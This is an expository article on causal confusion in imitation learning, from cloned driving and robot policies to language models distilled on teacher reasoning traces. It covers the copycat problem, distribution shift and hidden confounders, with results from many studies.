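# Causal confusion in language models trained to imitate reasoning traces

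## Learning from demonstrations and from written reasoning

In imitation learning, a program learns a skill from recorded examples of an expert at work instead of from hand-written rules. Engineers have used it for decades to steer vehicles and robots. Since about 2022, they have similarly trained language models, usually smaller ones, to reproduce the reasoning that another model wrote out on a large number of problems. In control tasks, the learner can come to depend on something that merely correlates with the expert's actions and miss what the actions depend on. This fault is well documented in those tasks and is called causal confusion, or causal misidentification. Whether it also affects models that copy written reasoning is much less settled.

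### Behavioral cloning

The simplest method of this kind is behavioral cloning, which de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, trace back to 1964. It starts from a record of an expert doing the task, cut up into pairs. Each pair holds a state, meaning what the learner could observe at one moment (a camera image, for instance), and the action the expert took there (a turn of the wheel). From these pairs a computer fits a policy, a function that takes in a state and returns a probability for every possible action. Fitting means adjusting the policy's parameters $\theta$ until the expert's recorded actions come out as probable as possible:

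$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_E,\ a\sim \pi_E(\cdot\mid s)}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here $d_E$ is the states the expert encounters while acting, $\pi_E$ is the expert's way of choosing actions, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The loss in brackets is zero when the policy gives the expert's action a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls toward 0. Training an image classifier minimizes the same kind of loss.

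Developers usually judge such a program on examples they held back from training. This is a fair test for classifying photographs, since the label on one picture has no effect on the next picture. In cloning, however, each action affects the next state, and *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) identifies this as the difference between cloning and standard supervised learning. The held-back demonstrations all come from $d_E$, but when the policy acts on its own, its actions determine which states it encounters, and a small error can lead it to a state the expert never reached. This difference between the states in the training data and those the policy encounters is called distribution shift.

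Suppose a policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $T$ steps, and that after its first error it gets every later step wrong. An error at step $t$ then makes the remaining $T-t$ steps wrong, and summing over all steps gives an expected loss of at most roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, the bound is about 50 wrong steps. A photograph labeler with the same error rate would make an average of one mistake in 100 pictures. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) gives the same quadratic growth as the worst case for cloned language-model agents.

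This is a worst case, though, and a policy that can recover from small mistakes does far better. De Haan and colleagues acknowledge that careful engineering has made plain cloning work on several practical problems. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, mentions tasks that programs learned from human demonstrations after competing reinforcement-learning methods had failed to learn them. So distribution shift alone is not enough to predict which policies will fail.

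### Causes, correlates and interventions

De Haan and colleagues argue, more specifically, that a policy can predict the expert's actions very well on held-out data because it relies on the wrong part of the state.

An apprentice watches a gardener for 100 summer days and records whether she waters the beds each day. She waters when the soil is dry. She also wears a straw hat on hot days, and because heat dries the soil, she tends to wear the hat on the days she waters. Suppose she waters on 40 days, wears the hat on 40, and does both on 38. The rule "water when the hat is on" then matches what she did on 96 of the 100 days, and it would do about as well if the apprentice watched her for another 100 days.

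Dry soil is a cause of the watering. The hat is a correlate, which varies with the watering but doesn't cause it. In imitation learning, this is called a nuisance variable or nuisance feature. The heat is a confounder, a common influence that makes the hat and the watering vary together although neither affects the other. When the apprentice takes over the garden, he wears a hat every day because he likes hats, so he waters every day and overwaters the beds. The change of gardener broke the link between the hat and the watering but not the link between dry soil and the watering.

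More watching would not have reliably exposed the bad rule, but an intervention would have. To intervene is to set a variable to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and observe what changes. If the apprentice persuades the gardener to wear the hat every day, she still waters on 40 days in 100. The probability of watering given that he sees the hat, usually written $p(\text{water}\mid\text{hat})$, is 38/40, or 95%. The probability given that he gets her to wear it, written $p(\text{water}\mid do(\text{hat}))$, is 40%. If he instead soaks the soil at dawn, she stops watering.

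In a task that unfolds over time, the recent past is always a confounder. The expert's previous state and action affect everything the learner sees now, so the current observation contains signs of what the expert was already doing, such as a dashboard light that is on because the driver is braking. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a policy can predict the expert's responses to interventions only if it uses the correct causal graph, which shows which observed variables influence the action. They also note the standard result that recordings alone do not, in general, determine this graph.

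### Distillation on reasoning traces

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prefix, which is the question plus everything written so far. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes before its answer. In distillation on traces, a student model learns to predict the traces that a teacher model writes.

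Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, describe the usual recipe. The teacher receives questions with known answers and writes a trace and an answer for each. The developers throw away every example whose final answer is wrong. Then they fine-tune the student on the rest, which means continuing the training of an existing model on new data. Write $q$ for the question and $y$ for the trace followed by the answer, with $y_t$ the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ all the tokens before it. The student minimizes the negative log-likelihood of the teacher's text:

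$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(q,y)}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid q,\, y_{<t})$$

If we call the prefix $(q, y_{<t})$ the state and the token $y_t$ the action, each term becomes $-\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)$, which is the cloning loss from the driving example. The teacher is the expert, and the states come from text it wrote. Some researchers use the older name. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025), for example, writes out this sum for reasoning that an expert model produced and calls it behavioral cloning.

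A single trace contains many small demonstrations. The training corpus in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) has 536,258 examples and about 906 million token positions that count toward the loss, or nearly 1,700 per example. The loss weights all positions equally, so a badly predicted "Wait" adds as much to it as an equally badly predicted digit in a sum. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out that a filler token in the reasoning also counts as much as a token of the action that the agent then carries out.

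The student is also subject to distribution shift. During training it continues text written by the teacher, but afterwards it has to continue its own text, including any mistakes. Language researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) treats it as an instance of the same shift that affects cloned policies. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) measures the shift directly in two programming agents, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, that were trained to clone a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It converts the session history at each turn into a vector and compares the students' vectors with the expert's. The gap widened as the sessions went on.

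Discarding traces with wrong answers removes some bad data, but the filter checks only the final answer. In *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022) examined teacher outputs that had passed the filter on a date arithmetic test and found reasoning errors in 27.6% of them, though their follow-up experiments suggested that these faulty traces could still help the student. The filter also tilts the data toward easier problems. In *HEAL*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) sampled a 32-billion-parameter teacher 64 times on each problem of the 2025 AIME, a hard mathematics competition, and got no correct attempts for about 13% of the hard problems. Under the standard recipe, the student never sees a solution to those problems.

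### From short rationales to long traces

In early work, very large models solved more problems when prompted to reason step by step, but small models given such prompts mostly wrote illogical steps. Ho and colleagues therefore fine-tuned models of 0.3 to 6.7 billion parameters on rationales, an older term for short traces, written by a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the largest student model reached 33%, against 15% for the same model fine-tuned on answers alone. On a commonsense quiz, training on rationales gave the worse result, 57% against 76%. Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, got an 11-billion-parameter model to 22% on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K, compared with 8% without rationales. Redoing its sums with a calculator raised the score to 38%, so a good part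 of its remaining errors came from arithmetic. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, trained a student to predict the rationale and the answer as separate tasks, so it could skip the rationale at test time. A version with 770 million parameters still beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, prompted with a few examples, on one benchmark.

Long traces came with reasoning models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) presents a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. The model writes thousands of tokens of deliberation, in which it checks its work and changes approach. DeepSeek then built a set of about 800,000 samples, including some 600,000 reasoning samples with correct answers, and fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters on it. These models received no reinforcement learning. The distilled model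 with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, while a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by large-scale reinforcement learning instead solved 47.0%. Results like that made imitating traces the way to get a small reasoning model with less compute. DeepSeek also removed traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or code blocks, so it selected for layout as well as correctness.

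By 2026, fine-tuning on traces was often one stage in a longer process. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026) fine-tunes its student on 2,301 filtered teacher sessions as a "cold start" before further training. *CompassOPD* (2026) uses the stage specifically to bring the student's style, format and reasoning length closer to the teacher's before on-policy distillation, in which the teacher scores what the student writes. Its filter keeps any response that ended normally and was not empty, without checking the answer. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reverses the order for its largest model, with reinforcement learning first and a targeted round of fine-tuning at the end. Others still rely on traces directly. *CoTu at EXACT 2026* (2026), an entry in a contest in explainable question answering, trains on the thinking traces of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) notes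 that companies with leading proprietary models now often hide their full traces or show only summaries, though students learn something even from the summaries.

### What a better score leaves open

Training on traces does not always help. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that most students scored lower on five mathematics benchmarks after distillation than before. Most students improved on harder puzzle tasks, which the researchers had chosen because the teachers were far ahead on them. The students in the mathematics tests were recent models that had already learned a good deal of reasoning, which may be why the teachers' traces did not help them, but the researchers do not commit to an explanation.

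When scores do rise, reading the traces is a poor way to find out why. In *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, by Li, Hessel and colleagues (2023), human raters found the reasoning of students with at most 1.3 billion parameters comparable to that of a much larger teacher. Tests on altered problems are more informative, though early results are mixed. Ho and colleagues noticed that many of their test questions shared templates with the training questions, so they split the data again so that no template appeared on both sides. The students kept a meaningful part of their ability. Magister and colleagues trained a student to join the last letters of two words, and it scored zero when given three. On a coin-flipping puzzle, a student trained on two flips scored 87% on three, against 13% for the baseline, but had no advantage on four.

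*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on training, holds that fine-tuning on examples teaches format, phrasing and the general shape of a good answer, but not why the expert's approach was good. That may be right, but it doesn't distinguish between three things a model might have learned if it solves more word problems after such training. It may have learned the inferences, so that each line it writes follows from the earlier ones and would change if the numbers did. It may have learned a useful form, such as writing down intermediate results and handling one piece at a time, which could help a model that already had the knowledge it needed. Or it may have learned only the look of reasoning, and get its answers by matching test questions to similar material in the training data. All three kinds of model could get the same score on held-out questions, but their performance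 should differ when the problem changes, or when an early step goes wrong and the model has to continue from its own mistake.

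## How imitation agents learn the wrong cues in control tasks

In control tasks, researchers can run a cloned policy and watch what it does, so they can tell apart policies that score alike on held-out demonstrations. De Haan and colleagues use a hypothetical car to show how a policy can learn the wrong cue. Two networks with the same architecture learn to drive from the same demonstrations. Network A sees the windshield and the dashboard, while network B sees the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the training data closely. But the dashboard has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes, and network A learns to brake when the light is on. As a result, it doesn't brake for pedestrians on the road, whereas network B does.

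The light is an effect of braking, and it predicts braking only because braking lasts longer than one frame. The confounder is the previous state and action. Write $A^t$ for the expert's action at time $t$, and suppose a pedestrian steps into the road at time $t-1$. The driver brakes, and that turns on the light. At time $t$ the pedestrian is still there, so the driver is still braking:

$$\text{light}^t \leftarrow A^{t-1} \leftarrow \text{pedestrian}^{t-1} \rightarrow \text{pedestrian}^t \rightarrow A^t$$

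The light and the braking are correlated in the recordings, but the light doesn't cause the braking. When network A drives, its own output controls the light. The light is off at the start, so the network doesn't brake and the light stays off, regardless of what is in the road.

Network A drove worse than network B even though it had more information. De Haan and colleagues identify causal confusion by this pattern, in which an extra input makes the policy perform worse once its own actions determine what it observes.

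### Adding the previous action to the input

The measurements come from five standard simulated tasks. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and in Hopper, a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The other three are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained by reinforcement learning.

Each task had two versions. In the confounded version, the learner's input included the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit in the corner of the screen in the Atari games. In the original version, random noise replaced the extra number, and the game screens had no digit. The networks and demonstrations were the same in both versions.

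All the policies reached near-zero error on held-out expert data. When the researchers ran them, the original policies approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The confounded policies either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never did. In Pong, the confounded policy had lower validation loss but also earned lower reward, so choosing between the two by validation loss would have selected the policy that played worse.

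Statistics on the demonstrations did not reveal the planted nuisance variable either. A standard method of causal discovery tests whether an observed variable still carries information about the action once the previous state and action are known. In MountainCar, the two real causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Given the previous state and action, these figures fell to 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the method would have ruled out all three as causes. The simulation is deterministic, so the previous state and action completely determine the present state, which then adds no information about the action.

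### Driving with and without history

The researchers had planted the previous action in a form that a network could read directly. As an example where nobody planted a cue, de Haan and colleagues cite *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019). Wang and colleagues trained policies to imitate the navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames. The policies received the front camera image and a generated overhead view of nearby cars and pedestrians. In some versions, the overhead view also showed the path the car had just driven. The tests took place at eight locations outside the training data, and the game's own driver took over whenever the car was stuck for 30 seconds.

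| Overhead view | Own path shown | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel up | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Direction of travel up | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| North up | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |
| North up | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |

De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first two rows. Perplexity here means the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions on held-out data, which is the cloning loss. A perplexity of 0.834 corresponds to a typical probability of about 43% for the expert's action, and 0.989 to about 37%. So the policy with history predicted the expert better, but it drove only 54% as far between interventions as the policy without history and had nearly twice as many collisions.

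The results varied a lot between runs (the standard deviation of the 6.49 collisions is 5.72), so a single pair of rows would be weak evidence, but the north-up pair shows the same reversal. Wang and colleagues also tried adding a road map, which made the loss slightly worse, at 1.010, and cut the distance to 218.94. That looks like ordinary overfitting, where prediction and driving get worse together, whereas with the car's own path, prediction improved while driving got worse.

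### The copycat problem

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) argue in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* that in many cases the nuisance feature is the expert's previous action, which the policy learns to repeat. They call this the copycat problem and expect it when the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can easily recover past actions from its observations. Driving meets both conditions because drivers hold the brake or throttle for many frames in a row, and two consecutive frames are enough to show which one the driver was pressing.

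In a hypothetical 100-step demonstration, a car waits at a red light with the brake on for 40 steps, then the light turns green and the driver holds the throttle for the other 60. The first step has no previous action, which leaves 99 predictions. The rule "repeat the last action" gets 98 of them right and misses only step 41. But if this rule controls a car that is braking at the light, it will keep braking and the car will never start. A policy that bases its actions on the light but misreads the color in two of the 99 frames gets 97 predictions right. It would rank below the copying rule in validation, but it would drive almost normally.

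A policy that outputs probabilities has the same problem. After a braking step, the driver in this demonstration braked again 39 times out of 40, so a policy that uses only the last action learns to press the throttle with a probability of 1/40. Its average loss over the 99 predictions is only about 0.047. If it samples its actions from these probabilities, the car waits 40 steps on average and then pulls away, whether the light is green or red.

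To find out whether real clones do this, Wen and colleagues used six simulated robots and hid their velocities, so a single observation lacked information the policy needed. They cloned a policy that received the two latest observations. They then recorded the expert and the clone, and trained a small network for each to predict its next action from only its previous nine. A clone that responds to its surroundings as the expert does should be about as hard to predict, but the clone was easier to predict in all six tasks. In Hopper, the mean squared error was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. In Humanoid, it was 0.69 for the expert and 0.018 for the clone. The clones also failed visibly. A two-legged walker kept its right knee extended when it should have bent it, and fell over. Some clones controlling a running robot never moved it from its resting position.

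For each of the six tasks, Wen and colleagues then measured how much more predictable the clone was than the expert and what share of the expert's reward it earned. Clones with a larger gap in predictability earned a smaller share. This doesn't show that copying caused the loss, because there are only six tasks, they vary widely in difficulty, and a hard task might make a clone both more predictable and less successful. Better evidence is that predictability fell and reward rose in every task when they trained the policies to discard information about the previous action.

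The same experiments don't consistently show the symptom that de Haan and colleagues describe, in which more input makes a clone perform worse. Clones with two observations beat clones with one in five of the six tasks, in one case scoring 820 against −38. The second observation gave the policy the velocities it lacked, which usually helped more than copying hurt, so an extra input can improve the score even when it causes confusion.

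A policy can also learn to repeat its past behavior without receiving a history as input. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in the driving simulator CARLA on a single camera image, a navigation command and the car's current speed. When a car in the training data stops, say at a red light, it stays stopped in almost every frame that follows, so low speed is correlated with not accelerating. The cloned policies stopped too often and had difficulty starting again, which the researchers call the inertia problem. They also trained the network to predict the speed from the image, so that it relied less on the speed reading. In an unfamiliar town and weather, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, though some cars still failed to restart.

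### Whether this is a separate fault

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, agree that cloned policies come to rely on past actions, but they reject causal confusion as the explanation. They attribute the problem to distribution shift made worse by feedback. When a policy makes an error, the error becomes part of its next input, and a policy that relies on its last action repeats the mistake. Every learner makes some prediction errors, but they argue that these become a problem because they concentrate in situations the policy's own mistakes lead to.

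Spencer and colleagues base part of their case on the definition of confounding. The state $s$ and the action $a$ are unconfounded when $p(a \mid do(s)) = p(a \mid s)$, meaning that the action depends on the state in the same way whether we set the state or only observe it. A common cause that the learner can observe does not break this equality once the learner takes it into account. In the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, the learner could observe all the relevant variables, and Spencer and colleagues found no true confounder. They argue that cloning recovers the expert's policy given unlimited data that covers every state. The only sources of failure would then be too little data or a model that can't represent that policy.

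Spencer and colleagues also ran plain behavioral cloning on standard benchmarks, with 25 expert trajectories per task, both with and without the previous action as an input. In MountainCar, one of the tasks where de Haan and colleagues had found causal confusion, the expert scored −99.6, the clone −107.8 and the clone with the previous action −105.4. In the walking task, adding the previous action lowered the mean score from 5,349 to 4,451, but the runs varied so much that this may be chance. Spencer and colleagues attributed the earlier, weaker results to optimization and the choice of model. Their results don't contradict the original finding outright, since de Haan and colleagues had reported that some confounded policies catch up with enough demonstrations, but they do show that including the previous action is not harmful in itself.

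The 100-step example partly supports Spencer and colleagues. If the learner can see the light, the rule "go on green" makes no errors in the demonstration, while copying the previous action makes one. Copying is easy to find and fits the data very well, but the "go on green" rule fits better. A flexible enough model, trained on enough such demonstrations, should eventually learn to use the light.

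But the argument depends heavily on the data covering every state. A competent driver never sits braking at a green light for 30 seconds, so no recording of competent driving contains that situation, however long it is. Spencer and colleagues build this into their own error bound. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error rate on the expert's states, $T$ the number of steps and $u$ the most that one wrong action can cost. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the learner visits a state and how often the expert does. The extra cost of cloning is then at most

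$$\min(T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\ T^2\varepsilon)$$

With 100 steps, a 1% error rate, $u = 1$ and $C = 5$, the learner makes at most 5 extra errors, against dozens in the worst case. If the learner reaches a state the expert never visits, $C$ is infinite and the quadratic worst case applies again. They agree that the learner then has to go back to the expert, as in the DAgger method. They also grant that if a common cause is hidden from the learner, the causal account is right and even unlimited data won't help. That case is not unusual. In CARLA, for instance, the expert knew the exact position of every vehicle and pedestrian, while the learner had one camera.

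The two sides disagree more about what to call the problem than about what happens. In both accounts, a policy fails because the demonstrations contain too few situations in which the cue and the cause occur separately. To fix this, De Haan and colleagues want to identify the true causes through interventions, while Spencer and colleagues would correct for distribution shift with a simulator and the existing demonstrations, where coverage allows it.

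More data of the same kind may not be enough. Codevilla and colleagues trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of test drives that failed because the car stood still rose with the amount of data. In most conditions, 10 hours gave the best results. They blame the data's lack of variety, since each extra hour mostly added more of the common behavior. This fits the distribution-shift account fairly well if "enough data" means enough coverage.

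### Recent results on robots and cars

Robot learning has since moved to diffusion policies, which start from random noise and refine it in steps into a short sequence of actions. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the predictability test on three simulated tasks. Older policies that output a single best action were again more predictable than the expert. In diffusion policies, the link between past and present actions was some 10 to 100 times weaker than in the demonstrations, but they still did worse when given a longer history. A history can therefore mislead a policy in ways other than making it copy the last action, and a test for copying would miss them.

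Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found such failures on a real two-armed robot, in four tasks that a robot can't do reliably without remembering what it has done. Giving the robot past camera images lowered its success rate from 40% to 25% at moving marshmallows to a bowl, and from 11% to zero at searching drawers for a key. The images raised its success rate in the other two tasks, but only to 5% and 21%. In the marshmallow task, the robot sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, or went back for more marshmallows after a successful grasp. It was repeating the order of events in the demonstrations regardless of what was in its gripper.

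Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute the problem to poor coverage of possible histories, since the number of histories grows exponentially with their length and the demonstrations contain few mistakes. In one of their simulations, a robot had to type a seven-digit code, so it needed to track how many buttons it had pressed. The researchers added a training objective that forced the network to represent this number. The network got better at predicting the count on unseen expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate dropped from 56% to 19%. The network had learned to infer the count from cues that were reliable only in the expert's recordings.

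Researchers disagree about how much data it takes to fix this. In a mug-swapping task, Sobol Mark and colleagues found that extra demonstrations first made the policy with history worse, but that with enough of them it caught up with their own method, which keeps only a few key moments from the past. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained close to 200 policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* and conclude that long histories are less fragile than earlier work had claimed. In a lifting task, a longer history did no harm, however much data they used. In two harder tasks it hurt when data was scarce, and the gap shrank as they added demonstrations. The network's design also mattered, since a diffusion transformer mostly failed with long histories where another architecture worked. Sobol Mark and colleagues used a diffusion transformer, so some of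 their failures may come from the network. But Agarwal and colleagues also suspect that scarce data leads to overfitting and then to a larger shift when the policy acts, which is close to what Spencer and colleagues had argued.

In *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner*, Zhou, Shi and Li (2025) ran a driving test that was closer to an intervention. They took 3,888 recorded scenes from Waymo's self-driving cars, kept the first second of each, and generated alternative destinations that required, for example, a turn or a lane change. This gave them about 9,100 scenes in which the same past could call for different actions. A planner trained by imitation reached the destination in 51% of the original scenes and 21% of the new ones. That drop overstates the problem, because the planner followed the most probable of its six predicted paths without using the destination. When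 Zhou and colleagues let it follow whichever path ended nearest the destination, it succeeded in 31% of the new scenes. Some of the remaining gap may arise because the new destinations were harder to reach, as no human driver had driven to them in those scenes.

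## Where the comparison with reasoning traces holds and where it fails

Much of the explanation for causal confusion in control tasks also applies to text, because distillation on reasoning traces uses the same loss as behavioral cloning and is subject to the same distribution shift.

| | Driving | Reasoning traces |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner observes | Camera image, speed | The question and all tokens so far |
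| Action | Braking | Writing the next token |
| Cause of the action | A pedestrian | The facts in the prefix that the next inference depends on |
| Nuisance feature | The dashboard light | Wording, length or layout that goes along with an inference |
| Intervention | Switching the light on by hand and watching the driver | Rewriting part of the prefix and watching the teacher's next token |

Possible nuisance features are easy to find in reasoning traces. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) points out that traces carry the teacher's own habits of notation, formatting and splitting up a problem, and that strict imitation pushes the student to learn these too. Interventions are also much easier in text than in driving. A researcher can rewrite a prefix and run the teacher on it as often as the budget allows, but can't put a human driver through a hundred near-collisions.

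### Earlier tokens are real inputs

The comparison fails because earlier actions help cause later ones in a reasoning trace, but not in driving. A driver brakes in response to the road, so a second driver who took over at that moment would brake too. A language model has no input besides the prefix. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) models token generation causally, treating the next token as a fixed function of the prefix, the model and random noise. The teacher's earlier tokens are part of the prefix, so they are among the causes of the next one. If someone changes the line $x = 7$ in a trace to $x = 9$, a competent teacher's later lines should change as well. Hiding past actions from the learner helps against copycat driving, but in a reasoning trace it would remove the intermediate results that make the trace useful.

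*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) measures how strong this influence can be. The experimenters cut off a model's reasoning partway through a grid task and added one sentence that announced a double-check and then named the model's second-choice move as correct. In the 201 cases they analyzed, the added sentence always switched the model's preferred move when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. When that probability was 0.95 or above, the sentence still switched the preferred move 62.5% of the time. Control sentences indicated that the effect came mostly from the sentence's content rather than from the presence of extra text.

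Even a real input can mislead a model. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total over many turns. They planted wrong totals in the model's earlier answers and scored each new turn only on whether it correctly updated the previous total, so an earlier error did not automatically make the next turn wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 still fell as the share of planted errors rose, and larger models were affected too. These models had everything they needed for the next sum, yet past errors made them worse at it, which looks a lot like reliance on a nuisance feature. Qwen3 models with thinking mode on were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have weakened the tendency to continue a pattern, or that leaving the reasoning from earlier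 turns out of the history helped.

If the teacher received only the question, and the student sees the same question and the same earlier tokens, then nothing outside the prefix influences both the prefix and the teacher's next token, because the noise is fresh at each step. There is then no confounding or, in the notation of the driving debate, $p(y_t \mid do(\text{prefix})) = p(y_t \mid \text{prefix})$. Spencer and colleagues expect cloning to work in this case, given enough data and coverage. A deeper kind of confusion requires something that shaped the trace but does not appear in it.

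### When the learner's own output counts as evidence

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) use "causal confusion" to describe two faults. One is reliance on a visible nuisance variable, like the dashboard light. The other comes from a confounder that only the expert sees. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain how a hidden confounder affects a sequence model, which predicts each item in a sequence from the earlier ones.

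Ortega and colleagues' smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, so a model trained on records of this expert correctly learns that the opened box contains the prize. When the model has to choose, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, adds that choice to its history, and predicts a prize with certainty, though the true chance is one half. In the records, the choice of box was evidence about the prize because the expert's knowledge had caused it. The model's choice isn't evidence because no such knowledge caused it. Ortega and colleagues call the model's mistaken certainty a self-delusion.

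The remedy is to treat the model's own past actions as interventions. Write $\theta$ for the hidden fact, $a$ for the action and $o$ for what the learner observes afterwards. The two ways of updating differ by one factor:

$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

$$P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a)$$

The factor $P(a\mid\theta)$ is the probability that an informed expert would have taken this action. It belongs in the calculation only when the expert, not the learner, took the action.

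A second example, with five slot machines, shows how badly the factor can mislead a learner. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the learner starts with machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its choice as an intervention, it lowers the probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%, but if it treats the choice as the expert's, it raises the probability to 33% despite the loss. Against any one rival machine, each play of machine 3 multiplies the odds in its favor by 6 (0.6 divided by 0.1), and a loss only divides them by 3. The odds therefore double with every losing play, so losses on machine 3 can never give this learner a reason to switch. In one of the simulated runs, such a learner played machine 3, then machine 4, and then machine 3 eighteen times in a row, although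 machine 1 was the best. Only one of the three runs of this kind settled on machine 1, while all three runs with interventions did.

In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) extend the argument to tasks in which a hidden context stays fixed for a whole episode and the learner could work it out from the consequences of its actions. On the slot machine problem, they compared a learner that updates as though the expert had chosen its past actions with one that treats those actions as its own. After 2,000 plays, the second learner matched the expert wherever the feedback carried any information. A small change in the noise could take the first learner from success to complete failure, in which it repeated its first random choice forever and was right one time in five. They call this latching. It resembles the copycat problem but is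 caused by the hidden context. The first learner succeeded over a wider range of conditions when the expert was more error-prone, because the expert's mistakes made its histories more like the learner's own.

Swamy and colleagues also tested simulated robots that had to run at a target speed known only to the expert. Giving behavioral clones the last five time steps made them worse on average, although the history held clues to the target. Learners trained with DAgger, in which the expert labels situations that the learner reaches, did not decline sharply.

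Ortega and colleagues apply their argument directly to language models, where the hidden $\theta$ is whatever a writer knew or intended but did not write down. They hold that more data and a more expressive model will not remove the bias, but that it will be small when the visible text is informative about $\theta$. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) gives more reason for optimism about learning from recordings. It finds that a system trained only on passive data can learn to discover causes by experimenting, particularly when the data include explanations, and reasoning traces contain plenty of them. However, the paper also describes confounding as a remaining challenge for passive learners.

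Some hidden causes are harmless. Suppose a teacher silently decides on proof by induction and then writes one. A student that begins an induction proof has thereby chosen that plan, so it can safely treat its opening line as evidence of the plan. But starting a proof doesn't make the theorem true. The difference is whether the student's writing causes the fact it is taken as evidence for. Ortega and colleagues note that conditioning on the choice of box would have been correct if the choice had determined where the prize was.

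### How hidden causes get into traces

A teacher's written steps leave out much of its computation. A large teacher may compute internally that an equation has no whole-number solution and write only "Let me try another approach." The student has all the information the teacher used, since both see the same prefix. But a student too small to do the teacher's computation is in much the same position as one that lacks the information. It has to predict the change of approach from something else, perhaps the length of the current attempt.

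Sometimes the teacher really does have more information, as when developers show it the correct answer before it writes. Hossain, Kousar and Tourni (2026), in *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning*, prove what the best possible student then learns. Let $z$ be the prefix, $R$ the teacher's extra information, $A$ the next token, $q$ the teacher's probabilities and $p^\star$ those of the best student:

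$$p^\star(A\mid z)=\sum_{r} P(r\mid z)\,q(A\mid z,r)$$

The sum runs over the possible values $r$ of $R$, so the student learns an average of what the teacher would write, weighted by how likely each value is given the prefix. The remaining loss is $I(A;R\mid Z=z)$, the information the teacher's token carries about $R$ beyond what the prefix reveals. If the hidden answer makes the teacher write "even" on half the problems and "odd" on the rest, and the prefix gives no hint, the student assigns each word 50%, and more training cannot improve on that.

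Hossain and colleagues also measured when extra information helps. They cut off a small model's attempts partway and had it finish them with and without a reference solution. On attempts that had originally failed, it reached the right answer 77% of the time with the solution and 37% without. On attempts that had succeeded, the figures were 99% and 95%. So the teacher's advantage was greatest on the problems the student most needed to learn from.

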